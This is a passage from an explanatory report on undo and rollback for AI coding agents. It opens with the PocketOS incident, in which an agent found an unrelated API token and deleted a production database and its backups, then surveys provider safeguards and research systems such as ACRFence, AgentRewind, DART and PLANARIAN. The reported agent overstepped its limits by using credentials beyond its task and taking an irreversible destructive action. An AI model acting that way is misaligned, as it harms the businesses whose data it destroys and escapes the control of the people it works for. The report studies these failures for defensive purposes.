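In April 2026, the Cursor agent mentioned in the previous section deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses. The database was on Railway, a cloud service for running applications.

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. The company's founder published a long account on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate setup for trying out changes. It then did the following:

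1. It ran into credentials that didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk on Railway's computers.
2. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID.
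4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this isn't good evidence of why the agent acted, though it fits the request, which included a volume ID but didn't mention an environment.

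Railway's *Backups* describes how customers could back up a volume by hand or on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. But deleting a volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent copy Crane could still restore was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records from the payment company Stripe. Businesses that had signed up with PocketOS in those three months no longer had accounts, but Stripe was still billing them because its records had not been rolled back.

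### What Railway recovered

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It turned out that it could. In an ABC News report, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes a post by Crane from that Sunday in which he says the data is back. (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday 27 April, probably because of time zones.)

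Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restore took 30 minutes, counting from when Cooper got involved. Crane had publicly notified Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but PocketOS was without its recent data from Friday until Sunday.

The following week, Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was "back up with all their data". No outsider seems to have checked this, but Crane would probably have complained if anything was missing, since he had been attacking Railway in public and had already contacted lawyers. Some data presumably still had to be merged, because PocketOS had been running on the old copy all weekend.

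Which copy Railway used is less clear. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. He also says the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which might mean their contents survived. The disaster backups seem the more likely source, but neither he nor Cooper says so outright.

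Some press accounts do not reflect the recovery. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine writes that the data could not be fully recovered. Both match Crane's first post, which his later one supersedes. Leib reports the recovery correctly but calls Cursor a Railway product and credits Cursor with safeguards that Railway introduced.

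Other customers couldn't count on the same outcome. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a user deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway for any backup, even one from its own infrastructure. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. Crane's post had millions of views and the other customer's had one reply. It's hard not to suspect that this made a difference, though there may have been a technical reason why disaster backups couldn't help.

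### Why a local checkpoint couldn't help

The agent's request changed no project files, so neither Cursor's checkpoints nor a shadow repository would have had anything to restore.

Even a snapshot of a whole virtual machine would only have brought back an agent about to delete a volume that no longer existed.

A sandbox might have prevented the deletion, though. In a container with only the files for the staging task, the agent might never have found the token. If the container had also blocked requests to Railway's API, the agent could not have used the token from inside it.

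### What a provider can do

With *delayed deletion*, a service disconnects the data when it receives the request but destroys it only after a waiting period. Until then, undo means canceling the scheduled deletion. Railway already did this for volumes that customers deleted in its dashboard, giving them 48 hours and emailing them a link to restore the volume. The API had no such delay, and Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on it to carry out requests directly. After the incident, Railway added the 48 hours to API deletions and delayed the deletion of backups too. A staff member confirmed the new grace period for volumes in a reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

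Crane would have had plenty of time. But 48 hours is a bit short for small companies, because a deletion at 17:00 on Friday may go unnoticed until 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours later.

Delayed deletion also doesn't help with a mistake inside the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad describes running a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. The volume still existed, so Railway had no deletion to cancel, and docrocket-mad had to ask staff to look for a disaster backup.

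Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. An ordinary "are you sure?" prompt is much weaker. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the agent would have answered yes, or made a second API call if one was required. One commenter had built APIs in which the first request returns a list of everything the deletion would affect, plus a code that the second request must include. This might have stopped PocketOS's agent if the list had included the word "production". A delay is still safer, because it works even when the agent is confident that it should delete the data.

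*Versioned objects* protect against overwriting as well. Each time a program replaces or deletes a file, the storage service keeps the old contents as an earlier version. If the shop's agent replaced every product photo with the wrong one, the owner could restore the previous version of each. But somebody with enough access can delete the old versions too, and services usually don't keep them forever.

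Railway does something similar when a customer restores a backup. It connects a new volume containing the old data and keeps the previous volume, so a mistaken restore doesn't destroy the current data, though it does remove any backups newer than the one restored. For PostgreSQL databases, customers can also turn on Railway's point-in-time recovery, which keeps its log of changes in a separate storage area.

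A backup should also be protected from whatever might delete the original. At PocketOS, one token was enough to delete both. A better arrangement would let the application's login add backups but require a separate login, which the agent can't find, to delete them.

Keeping a copy with a different company protects against the provider's mistakes as well. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund worth $124 billion that would have lost all its data on Google Cloud without a third-party backup. The fund had replicated its data across regions, but that didn't stop the deletion. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, so customers who kept their only backups on Railway may not have been able to reach them.

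Some people whose data an agent deletes have no other copy. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show can't air.

Narrow access tokens prevent the harmful request instead of preparing for it. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He admits that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious.

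Both are partly right. The token types Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but Crane needed a limit on what it could do. A staging token would presumably have prevented the deletion. But to manage domains for the live service, Crane would have needed a token that worked in production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's list suggests that such a token could change domains without also being able to delete volumes.

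Railway now recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. PocketOS's agent didn't use the tools it was supposed to use and searched the disk for a token instead, which an agent with an MCP connection can also do. Abdelwahab's claim that the MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### Restricting access or improving undo

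Many Hacker News commenters thought the discussion of confirmations and delays missed the point. One wrote that the fix "needs to be permissions rather than ergonomics", because an agent will automate its way past any obstacle it has permission to pass. For the actions in the table above, permissions are clearly the better fix. Once a recipient has read an email, no provider can undo that, so it's better if an agent with no reason to email customers can't.

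It also fits the PocketOS case, where the agent could have done everything Crane wanted without access to production or the ability to delete that volume.

But agents need some write access to be useful. When one participant suggested that all destructive actions should require a person, another replied that nobody could then automate the removal of anything. Old test environments, for example, cost money until somebody deletes them. Madden argues that people ought to be able to hand database work to an agent and expect it to be safe. Permissions alone can't ensure that, because even if they stop an agent from deleting the price table, an agent allowed to update prices can still enter a wrong one.

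Permissions also depend on somebody setting them correctly in advance. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Delayed deletion would have protected him anyway, since it doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake.

It makes sense to restrict access first, especially to actions that are rare or can't be undone, and to rely on undo for the changes an agent's job requires. An agent that cleans up test environments could have permission to delete staging volumes, with a delay, and no access to production or backups.

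The shop's owner could give the agent a database login that can change products but not orders, and a mail token that can send only to the owner's address. The agent could then test the mail service without accidentally emailing customers. But it could still set every price wrong, and the owner would need the old prices to restore them.

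## What happens when an agent continues after a rollback

Suppose the shop's owner restores both the code and the conversation, then makes the same request again. The restored conversation no longer shows that the agent has already discounted the prices in the hosted database. If the agent takes another 30% off, the product that originally cost 19.98 will go from 13.99 to 9.79. The agent will probably send a second test email too.

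Some actions are safe to repeat. Setting a price to 13.99 gives the same result however often the agent does it, so programmers call it *idempotent*. Taking 30% off isn't idempotent, and neither is sending an email or transferring money.

### Idempotency keys

A program can make a payment safe to repeat by sending an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the service recognize a request it has already handled. Suppose an ordinary program asks a bank to transfer $500 and sends the key `7f3a`. The bank makes the transfer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The program repeats the request with the same key. The bank finds `7f3a` in its records and returns the first confirmation without transferring the money again.

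This only works if the second request has the same key as the first. An ordinary program can save the key before sending anything and read it back after a crash. A language model writes its requests from scratch, and after a rollback it may write a new key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number, which serves as the key, and the bank transfers the money.
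2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
3. The agent's framework automatically restores a checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent, which now has no record of the transfer, requests it again with a new reference number.
5. The bank finds no earlier request with that number and sends another $500.

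Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers. The crash could be an accident, but Bob also has a reason to cause it.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's command-line interface, running the open model Qwen3-32B in place of Claude. They simulated the bank and other services, and the bank checked for repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs with a restore produced duplicates, compared with none of the 10 runs without one.

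The test is small and uses a fairly weak model. A more capable agent might check the account's recent transfers before paying, though nothing in the restored conversation would give it a reason to. Zheng and colleagues also note that a model can write different text from the same input, even at its most predictable setting, because of rounding in graphics processors. That hardly matters here, since reference numbers are supposed to be random and any new one will differ.

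The harness could create the key and save it where a rollback can't erase it, but it would still have to determine when to use the old key. If the restored agent asks to send Bob $450, it isn't clear whether this is a corrected version of the first payment or a second payment.

### Duplicate actions in 12 frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reported issues from 12 agent frameworks and products. In LangGraph, a library for building agents as a graph of steps, tools run again when an agent resumes. CrewAI users reported repeated runs and resent emails. Retries in n8n led to repeated charges, and in Claude Code, a tool ran again after the user approved it. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

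Some of these issues don't involve a restore. The Cursor entry, for example, is about the undo fault mentioned earlier, which affected other agents' changes. The survey therefore shows that duplicate actions are a familiar problem in agent software, but it doesn't show how many result from rollbacks.

### Replaying the first response or starting a new branch

ACRFence is a proposed program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. The log would survive a rollback. When a restored agent makes a call, a small language model would compare it with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps that normally change between attempts.

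If the amount and recipient are the same, ACRFence would return the recorded response without contacting the bank, so the agent would get its confirmation without paying Bob again. If the recipient is different, ACRFence would block the call, show the agent what it did before, and require it to start an explicit new branch. A rollback can also restore a one-time permission that the agent has already used, so the service that accepts the permission must record its use.

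This is a sensible way to deal with the output commit problem from the previous section when the action has already happened. But Zheng and colleagues didn't implement ACRFence in the paper, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. They acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be tricked. And if the user restores the checkpoint and wants to send Bob another $500, no comparison can settle whether the payment is intended, because the new request looks just like a repeat of the old one.

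### What the agent should remember

An agent that keeps its conversation after a rollback, as with "Restore code" in Claude Code, may rely on changes that no longer exist. But if the failed attempt disappears from the conversation, the agent may repeat the mistake.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by restoring the conversation and the files together and adding a note about the failed attempt. It saves a checkpoint before each decision the model makes. The agent has one tool to list earlier checkpoints and another to return to one. Before returning, the agent must write a note summarizing what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. AgentRewind then restores the project folder and the conversation to the chosen checkpoint and inserts this note, along with any from earlier rewinds.

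The main test used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it hadn't met. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed on the same one five times in a row. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| What goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent carries on from where it is) | 62.2% |
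| Conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. When only the conversation was rolled back, the agent had to work with changes that were no longer in its conversation history. Zhuang and colleagues think that without the note, the agent was more likely to repeat decisions that had already failed.

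These versions are similar to the choices in Claude Code's rewind menu, although a person using that menu can tell the agent what went wrong. If nobody will write such a note, the results support restoring only the code at first, as suggested earlier for the shop.

One task shows why the agent needs to choose how far back to go. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for FITS, an astronomy file format, and then catalog a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. In all three of the following versions, the agent could ruin the catalog step:

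- An agent that couldn't rewind repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
- An agent that had to start over after every failure got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, it had met 8.
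- With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before the catalog step, and kept its repairs. The note warned it about the setting, and it met all 10.

Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which gives rewinding an advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers made, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent also relied on an outside check to detect its failures. Rewinding would probably help less in ordinary work, where a mistake may go unnoticed for hours.

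AgentRewind restores only the project folder. It takes the results of tool calls before the checkpoint from a log, so it doesn't run those calls again. But if the agent pays Bob after the checkpoint and then rewinds, the payment stands, and the agent may repeat it. The note could prevent this, provided the agent thinks to mention the payment. (PLANARIAN, which the next section covers, gives the agent a notice after a rollback.)

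### When later work depends on the part being undone

An agent may notice a mistake in an early step after it has used the result in a later one. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, picks one and sends the invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can easily restore the checkpoint from before the calendar search and repeat the search. But the invitations are still in people's inboxes, and the new search may find that nobody is free at that time.

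DART looks for a checkpoint that lets the agent repeat only the failed subtask. A possible restore point has to pass four tests:

- *Decidable*: DART can tell exactly which subtask failed, even if the agent has done the same kind of subtask several times.
- *Closed*: the subtask had reached a complete result at that point and wasn't halfway through a choice.
- *Separable*: going back there repeats only work from that subtask.
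- *Controllable*: the rules for the subtask's outside effects allow a rollback past that point.

DART also checks whether any later work that has already been committed used the subtask's output. If so, it blocks the rollback. Otherwise, it restores the latest checkpoint that qualifies. (It can also use a checkpoint from the very start of the subtask, which doesn't need to have a complete result.)

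In the calendar example, DART would block the local rollback and rerun the whole task. This would send everyone a second invitation, although Yang and colleagues call the fallback always safe. Rerunning a task is safe only if its outside effects are safe to repeat or somebody reverses them first.

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, form-filling and diagnosis tasks in which the agent had already committed some work. Resuming from DART's restore points always led to success, while going back to the start of the failed subtask never did. With DART, the agent repeated only one or two actions, compared with 16 to 29 when it reran the whole task. In a separate comparison, LangGraph's restore failed on one of four kinds of case, while DART succeeded on all four.

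Across five types of task, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. A review found that none of the 35 was unsafe and none of the 12 was blocked by mistake. With only 35 cases, though, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as about 8%.

The bigger limitation for coding agents is that people have to define the subtasks, their outputs and their possible restore points in advance. This is practical for an assistant that books meetings the same way every day, but a coding agent decides its steps as it works, and a plan made in advance might not have included the shop's request.

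### Checking a restore against what has already happened

Two papers from August 2026 define more formally what a safe continuation requires. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, look at the rules an agent has to follow after somebody changes its course. (Yusheng Zheng is the first author of both this paper and ACRFence.)

In the paper's main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, and authorizes a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. If the software checks only the restored files, it may request the same approval again or let the agent pay L as well.

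The paper therefore requires a log of authorizations that neither the agent nor a restore can change. When the agent makes a call after the restore, the software checks whether the call refers to an action already in the log. If it does, the software reuses the old authorization. Otherwise, the call needs a new one, and the school's policy has to allow it given everything in the log. The policy would block a new payment to L because the log already contains the payment to R.

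A restore, branch or merge is safe if it meets these conditions:

1. It keeps every result that the task still requires, unless whoever required the result has agreed to drop it.
2. Every sequence of actions it allows follows the policy, counting what the agent did before the restore.
3. The agent can never reach a point from which it can't finish.
4. As long as a required result is still possible, the agent has a permitted way to reach it.

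The last condition can rule out a combination of two plans that are each safe alone. Suppose a company must be able to release software in two ways. In a normal release, the agent gets approval and then deploys. In an emergency, it deploys and then files a report. The policy allows both sequences, but not deploying and then getting approval.

The checking algorithm starts with the two permitted sequences. It removes the emergency one, because once the agent has deployed, a normal release is no longer possible. The company requires a way to handle emergencies, and there is now none, so the algorithm removes the normal release too. No sequences remain, so it rejects the change with a proof that no safe set of rules exists. If some sequences had remained, they would have been the largest set that the software could safely allow.

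Zheng and colleagues' main finding is that this check accepts a change if and only if a safe way to continue exists. They checked the core of the method in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and ran 19 tests. Before the new rules take effect, the software checks again for new calls by the agent, since even one can make a safe restore unsafe.

The guarantee requires somebody to describe the workflow and the policy in advance. The software also needs information about which calls refer to the same action, because it can't work this out from their text. The algorithm lists possible orders one by one, and ten independent calls can occur in more than 3.6 million orders. Every tool call also has to go through the trusted software. PocketOS's agent deleted a volume with `curl` and a token it had found, and a log that covered only its official tools would not have recorded the deletion.

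### What "resume" should mean

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, asks whether frameworks keep their own promises when an agent stops and continues. An agent may stop because of a crash, or because it is waiting for a person to approve a payment. The paper defines six properties:

- *Prefix continuation*: the agent continues from the last recorded point, with the state it had there.
- *Effect exactly-once*: no task's outside effect happens twice on the same branch.
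- *Fork determinism*: if somebody goes back to a question and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
- *Checkpoint validity*: the framework refuses to save a checkpoint that contains invalid data.
- *Consume-once*: an approval can be used only once, and sending the same answer again has no effect.
- *Recovery determinism*: two recoveries from the same record make the same decisions about what to run again.

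Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose a person approves a payment, and later the framework receives a second "yes" for the same question. If a network fault repeated the message, the framework should do nothing. If the person went back to create a new branch, it should run the payment step again. Khan proves that no framework can always get this right if the two messages are identical. A framework that guesses at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. The message therefore needs a marker that identifies it as a retry or a new branch.

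Khan used a program to check that the six properties are consistent with each other, covering 7.4 million possible states in the largest run. Khan then tested five frameworks, mostly with simple scripted tasks instead of a language model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's output. A counter outside the framework recorded every effect. The table shows four of the five frameworks.

| Framework | What its documentation says | What happened after a crash |
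|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | A restored run doesn't repeat completed work | It repeated a completed step |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | A resumed run doesn't repeat successful steps | It repeated a completed step |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Work before a pause may run again and must be safe to repeat | Restoring a paused run repeated that work, as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Users can interrupt and resume runs | It couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

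CrewAI's error would be hard to notice because its saved state looked correct afterwards. Only the outside counter showed that the effect had happened twice. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the program's records showed one charge.

LangGraph did not repeat completed steps after a pause for approval, but it mishandled changed answers. When someone answered "yes", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "no", LangGraph saved the "no" but acted on the earlier "yes" and ran the tool again. This happened in all 80 test runs, which used two Claude models.

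An approval could also take effect more than once if several processes used it at the same time. With 16 processes, LangGraph carried out the approved action 16 times in every run. The approval remained usable while the approved step was running, so the processes didn't have to start at exactly the same moment. If a payment takes five seconds, a second copy of the approval that arrives during that time can trigger another payment.

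Khan's LangGraph add-on, REMIT, repairs several of these faults. One option makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before running the step, and only the first claim succeeds. The option is off by default because LangGraph reads a checkpoint the same way whether somebody wants to inspect it or continue from it, so without a special flag, inspecting a waiting task would use up its approval.

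These tests show that the faults exist in particular versions, but they don't measure how often users run into them. Khan, an independent researcher, is keeping the test code private until publication, so others can't easily check the results yet. But users had already reported some of the faults as bugs, which makes those findings more believable.

DBOS, a system that records each step's result in a database, passed every test Khan ran on it. Developers can explicitly mark a new branch and send a key with each answer, which provides the kind of marker the proof requires. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to continue after an approval, but few people would notice the delay because a model takes much longer to reply.

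Even DBOS can't guarantee that an outside service acts only once. Suppose the shop's mail service accepts the test email, but the computer crashes before DBOS records that the step is finished. After the restart, DBOS runs the step again. The recipient gets two emails unless the mail service supports idempotency keys and both requests use the same key.

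## Undoing remote changes with compensating actions

The logs and keys in the previous section can stop an agent from discounting the shop's prices twice, but they leave the first discount in place. A compensating action can remove it without restoring the whole database, in this case through a second update that writes the old prices back. This requires saving the old prices before the first update runs and writing the second update.

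### Sagas

Compensating actions come from database research. A transaction that runs for hours slows other users down, because the database usually locks whatever the transaction touches until it finishes. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a *saga*. Each short transaction takes effect and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. For each one, the programmer writes a compensating transaction to undo it.

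Suppose a saga books seats on three flights in the steps T1, T2 and T3. The compensating transactions C1 and C2 cancel the first two bookings. If the third flight turns out to be full, the database runs C2 and then C1. In general, a saga with n steps runs in one of two ways:

- T1, T2, ..., Tn
- T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

The last step needs no compensating transaction if the saga ends with it.

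A compensating transaction often can't just write the old value back. Suppose a flight has 100 reserved seats. The saga reserves one more, and then other customers reserve three, which makes 104. If C1 wrote back 100, the airline would lose track of the three other bookings. C1 has to subtract one from the current number, which gives 103.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also let a program save its own state between steps. After a failure, the database compensates only for the steps since the last save point, and the saga resumes from that point. This is close to what a coding agent needs when only the last part of a turn has gone wrong.

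"Sagas" also notes that a database can undo an ordinary transaction after a crash using only its log. To undo part of a saga, it needs the compensating programs, so those have to survive the crash too. One solution is to store them in the database.

All of this assumes that a programmer knows the steps in advance. With a coding agent, somebody or something has to come up with the compensating action during the turn.

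### Letting the model write the undo

An early proposal was to ask the language model how to undo an action. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that carries out actions chosen by a model. At the time, people usually checked a model's output before running it. Patil and colleagues argued that it's often easier to check the result afterwards, but then the user needs a way to undo a bad result, or at least limit the damage.

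For calls to online services, GoEX lets a developer supply pairs of actions and matching undo actions, and restrict the model to actions that have one. Otherwise, the model writes the undo itself, and GoEX records whether it worked so that the model is wrong at most once for each kind of call. Even one wrong undo could do damage in a live shop. Correctly paired function names may not be enough either. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, but the delete function might also require the number of messages to delete.

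For databases, Patil and colleagues offer two options. In the first, called reversal, the model receives the original statement and the table structure, then writes a new statement to undo the change. For the shop's 30% discount, it might divide each discounted price by 0.7. As the first section showed, a price that was originally 19.98 would then come back as 19.99.

GoEX tries to catch such errors by testing the undo in a container, on a small database that the model makes up. If the made-up product costs 10.00, the discount reduces it to 7.00 and the undo returns it to 10.00. The undo passes this test but still gets the real price wrong, because the model works from the command and the table structure, and neither contains the old prices.

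The second option, versioning, keeps the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This allows an exact undo, but other users may have to wait in the meantime, which is the problem sagas were meant to solve.

When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the model's access. A user might let the model read emails but not send them. GoEX also chooses which service's credentials to use by looking for the service's name in the user's request. This test is crude, since a request that mentions the bank only to tell the model not to touch it could presumably make GoEX use the bank's credentials.

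GoEX is now mainly of historical interest, but few systems have followed it. Among the works in the June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents*, the share with any rollback mechanism was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026, which makes 27 of 435 overall. (GoEX appeared in 2024, so the survey must have left it out or not counted its undo.)

The exact number is uncertain. When a second person independently classified more than half of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having rollback. Rollback is clearly rare, though, since 269 of the works deal with retrieving stored information. None of the surveyed works reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's state is corrupted, or how much it costs.

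SagaLLM, one of the surveyed systems, applies sagas to plans carried out by several agents. It works only if suitable compensating actions already exist, and according to Guo and colleagues, it doesn't restore local files or running programs.

### Snapshots that include remote calls

PLANARIAN, which Guo and colleagues described in September 2026, rolls back files, running programs and remote changes together. A program called the *state proxy*, rather than the model, generates the compensating action for a remote change. It sits between the agent and the remote service's MCP server, and uses rules written for that server.

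A PLANARIAN snapshot is called a *statepoint*. PLANARIAN takes one as follows:

1. It waits for running commands and MCP calls to finish, and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the sandbox, saves their memory with CRIU and takes a ZFS snapshot of the files.
3. It records the current position in the log of MCP calls.
4. If every part has succeeded, it marks the statepoint as valid. It then lets the programs continue.

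For a service that can't save versions of its own data, the remote part of a statepoint is just a position in a log, not a copy of the database. If a service offers snapshots, as Neon does, PLANARIAN can use those instead.

To roll back, PLANARIAN stops the sandbox and finds every remote call made after the recorded position. It runs the compensating action for each call, starting with the most recent, and restores the files. It restarts the saved programs last so they can't change anything while it rolls back the rest.

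Suppose the shop's owner takes a statepoint before the turn, when the log contains 12 calls. The agent edits `models.py`, deletes the test data and starts the development server, all inside the sandbox. The price update is call 13. A rollback to the statepoint reverses call 13, restores the files and stops the development server. One rollback should therefore undo the first four of the five changes.

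### How the proxy undoes the price update

In step 4 of the shop's turn, the agent sends an SQL statement that takes 30% off the prices. (SQL is the standard language for database commands.) Suppose it affects product 1, which costs 19.98, and product 2, which costs 25.00. The state proxy turns the request into three statements:

1. The first saves the rows that are about to change, with their prices of 19.98 and 25.00. Guo and colleagues call this copy the *pre-image*.
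2. The second is the agent's own statement, which changes the prices to 13.99 and 17.50.
3. The third records the keys of the affected rows, here 1 and 2. This is the *post-image*.

The proxy sends all three as a single transaction, so the prices can't change unless the database has also saved the old ones. To undo the update, the proxy writes 19.98 and 25.00 back into the two rows, so there is no rounding error. The same records also cover the other common ways to change a table:

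| What the agent's statement does | What the undo needs | What the undo does |
|---|---|---|
| Changes rows | The old rows | Writes the old values back |
| Deletes rows | The old rows | Puts them back |
| Adds rows | The keys of the new rows | Deletes them |

When the agent changes the same row twice, the proxy must undo the later change first. Suppose the agent applies the discount again by mistake, so that the price of product 1 goes from 19.98 to 13.99 and then to 9.79. The first log entry contains the old price 19.98, and the second contains 13.99. The proxy starts with the second entry, so it writes 13.99 and then restores the original 19.98. In the opposite order, it would leave the price at 13.99. The proxy therefore handles requests one at a time and logs them in order.

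The proxy logs the compensating action only after the database has confirmed the change, so if the proxy crashes between the two steps, the log may be missing an entry. The old rows should still exist, because the database saved them in the same transaction, but somebody might have to find and restore them by hand.

### What the agent knows afterwards

PLANARIAN keeps everything in the agent's conversation. After a rollback, it gives the harness a notice to add there. The notice reports the rollback, describes the restored state and summarizes what happened in earlier attempts from that point. The shop's agent could still read that it had changed the prices, and it would learn from the notice that the change is gone.

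PLANARIAN keeps these descriptions and summaries with each statepoint, and a rollback doesn't erase them. The user, the harness or the agent can read them when choosing where to return. This should help them avoid a statepoint that looks fine but has already led to failure twice.

If AgentRewind's results apply here, rolling back the conversation as well would help agents do better. Guo and colleagues leave the conversation alone to avoid interfering with the harness, which may shorten it in its own way. A harness could presumably roll back the conversation and then add PLANARIAN's notice.

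Guo and colleagues used three video games to test whether agents benefit from using rollback themselves. In a version of Mario, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Taking snapshots can change a game's timing, so they also tested an agent with snapshots but no rollback. It did better than the agent with neither but worse than the one with both, so rollback accounted for only part of the gain. Games suit this approach unusually well, since losing is obvious and nobody else is affected.

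### Trying two versions at once

PLANARIAN can also *fork* a statepoint, which creates a second sandbox with the same files and programs. The owner could have one agent add the discount as a percentage and another add it as a fixed amount, without either affecting the other's files.

The database is harder to divide. If both agents changed the same prices through one proxy, undoing one agent's work could overwrite the other's. PLANARIAN therefore blocks the second sandbox from using the proxy if the service can undo changes only through compensating actions. With a database that supports branches, such as Neon, each agent could have its own copy of the prices.

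Forks and rollbacks also make the next process checkpoint larger. CRIU can usually skip memory that hasn't changed since the last checkpoint, because Linux marks the parts that have. But restoring a program rewrites all its memory, so Linux marks all of it as changed and the next checkpoint has to save everything. An agent that rolls back often would need a full checkpoint after each rollback.

PLANARIAN clears these marks just before the restored program starts running, when its memory still matches the checkpoint. CRIU has a second safeguard, which forces a full checkpoint if a program started after the previous checkpoint was made. This prevents CRIU from combining the memory of two unrelated programs that had the same process number. PLANARIAN gets around this safeguard by changing the old checkpoint's recorded time to just after the restored program started. Programs that start later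 still trigger the safeguard and get a full checkpoint.

With 8 GB of memory in use, this made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times as fast as with CRIU's normal incremental method.

### What it costs

Guo and colleagues compared PLANARIAN with an ordinary container that saves nothing. For two of the three kinds of task, they also tested full snapshots, which save all the programs' memory every time. The table shows how much longer the tasks took.

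| Tasks | PLANARIAN | Full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks in a terminal | 1% | 20% |
| 16 DevOps tasks (building and configuring software) | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks through MCP | 3% | Not tested |

Most of the snapshot work happens while the agent waits for the model, as in DeltaBox. In the database tasks, the harness sometimes sent several requests in a row, which left less waiting time for snapshots. The rollbacks also took time.

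The extra SQL statements made each round trip to the database server take 1.3 times as long, but this added less than 0.3% to the total time because the model's replies take much longer than these calls. For a shop's products table, the delay from saving the old rows should hardly be noticeable. An update that changes millions of rows would be noticeably slower, because the database would have to copy all of them first.

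In all three tests, Guo and colleagues replayed the same recorded GPT-5.6-luna tool calls on each system, because a model might act differently each time. This makes the speed comparison fair, but it doesn't test whether an agent or a user would notice a mistake and choose the right statepoint. The database test also measured time, not whether every row came back with the right value.

### What the proxy doesn't cover

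The prototype's proxy can compensate only for SQL operations. Every other kind of service would need its own rules, written by someone who knows how to reverse each of its operations. This might be fairly easy for a calendar. The proxy would save an event before the agent moved it and move it back later, though the people invited might get two notifications.

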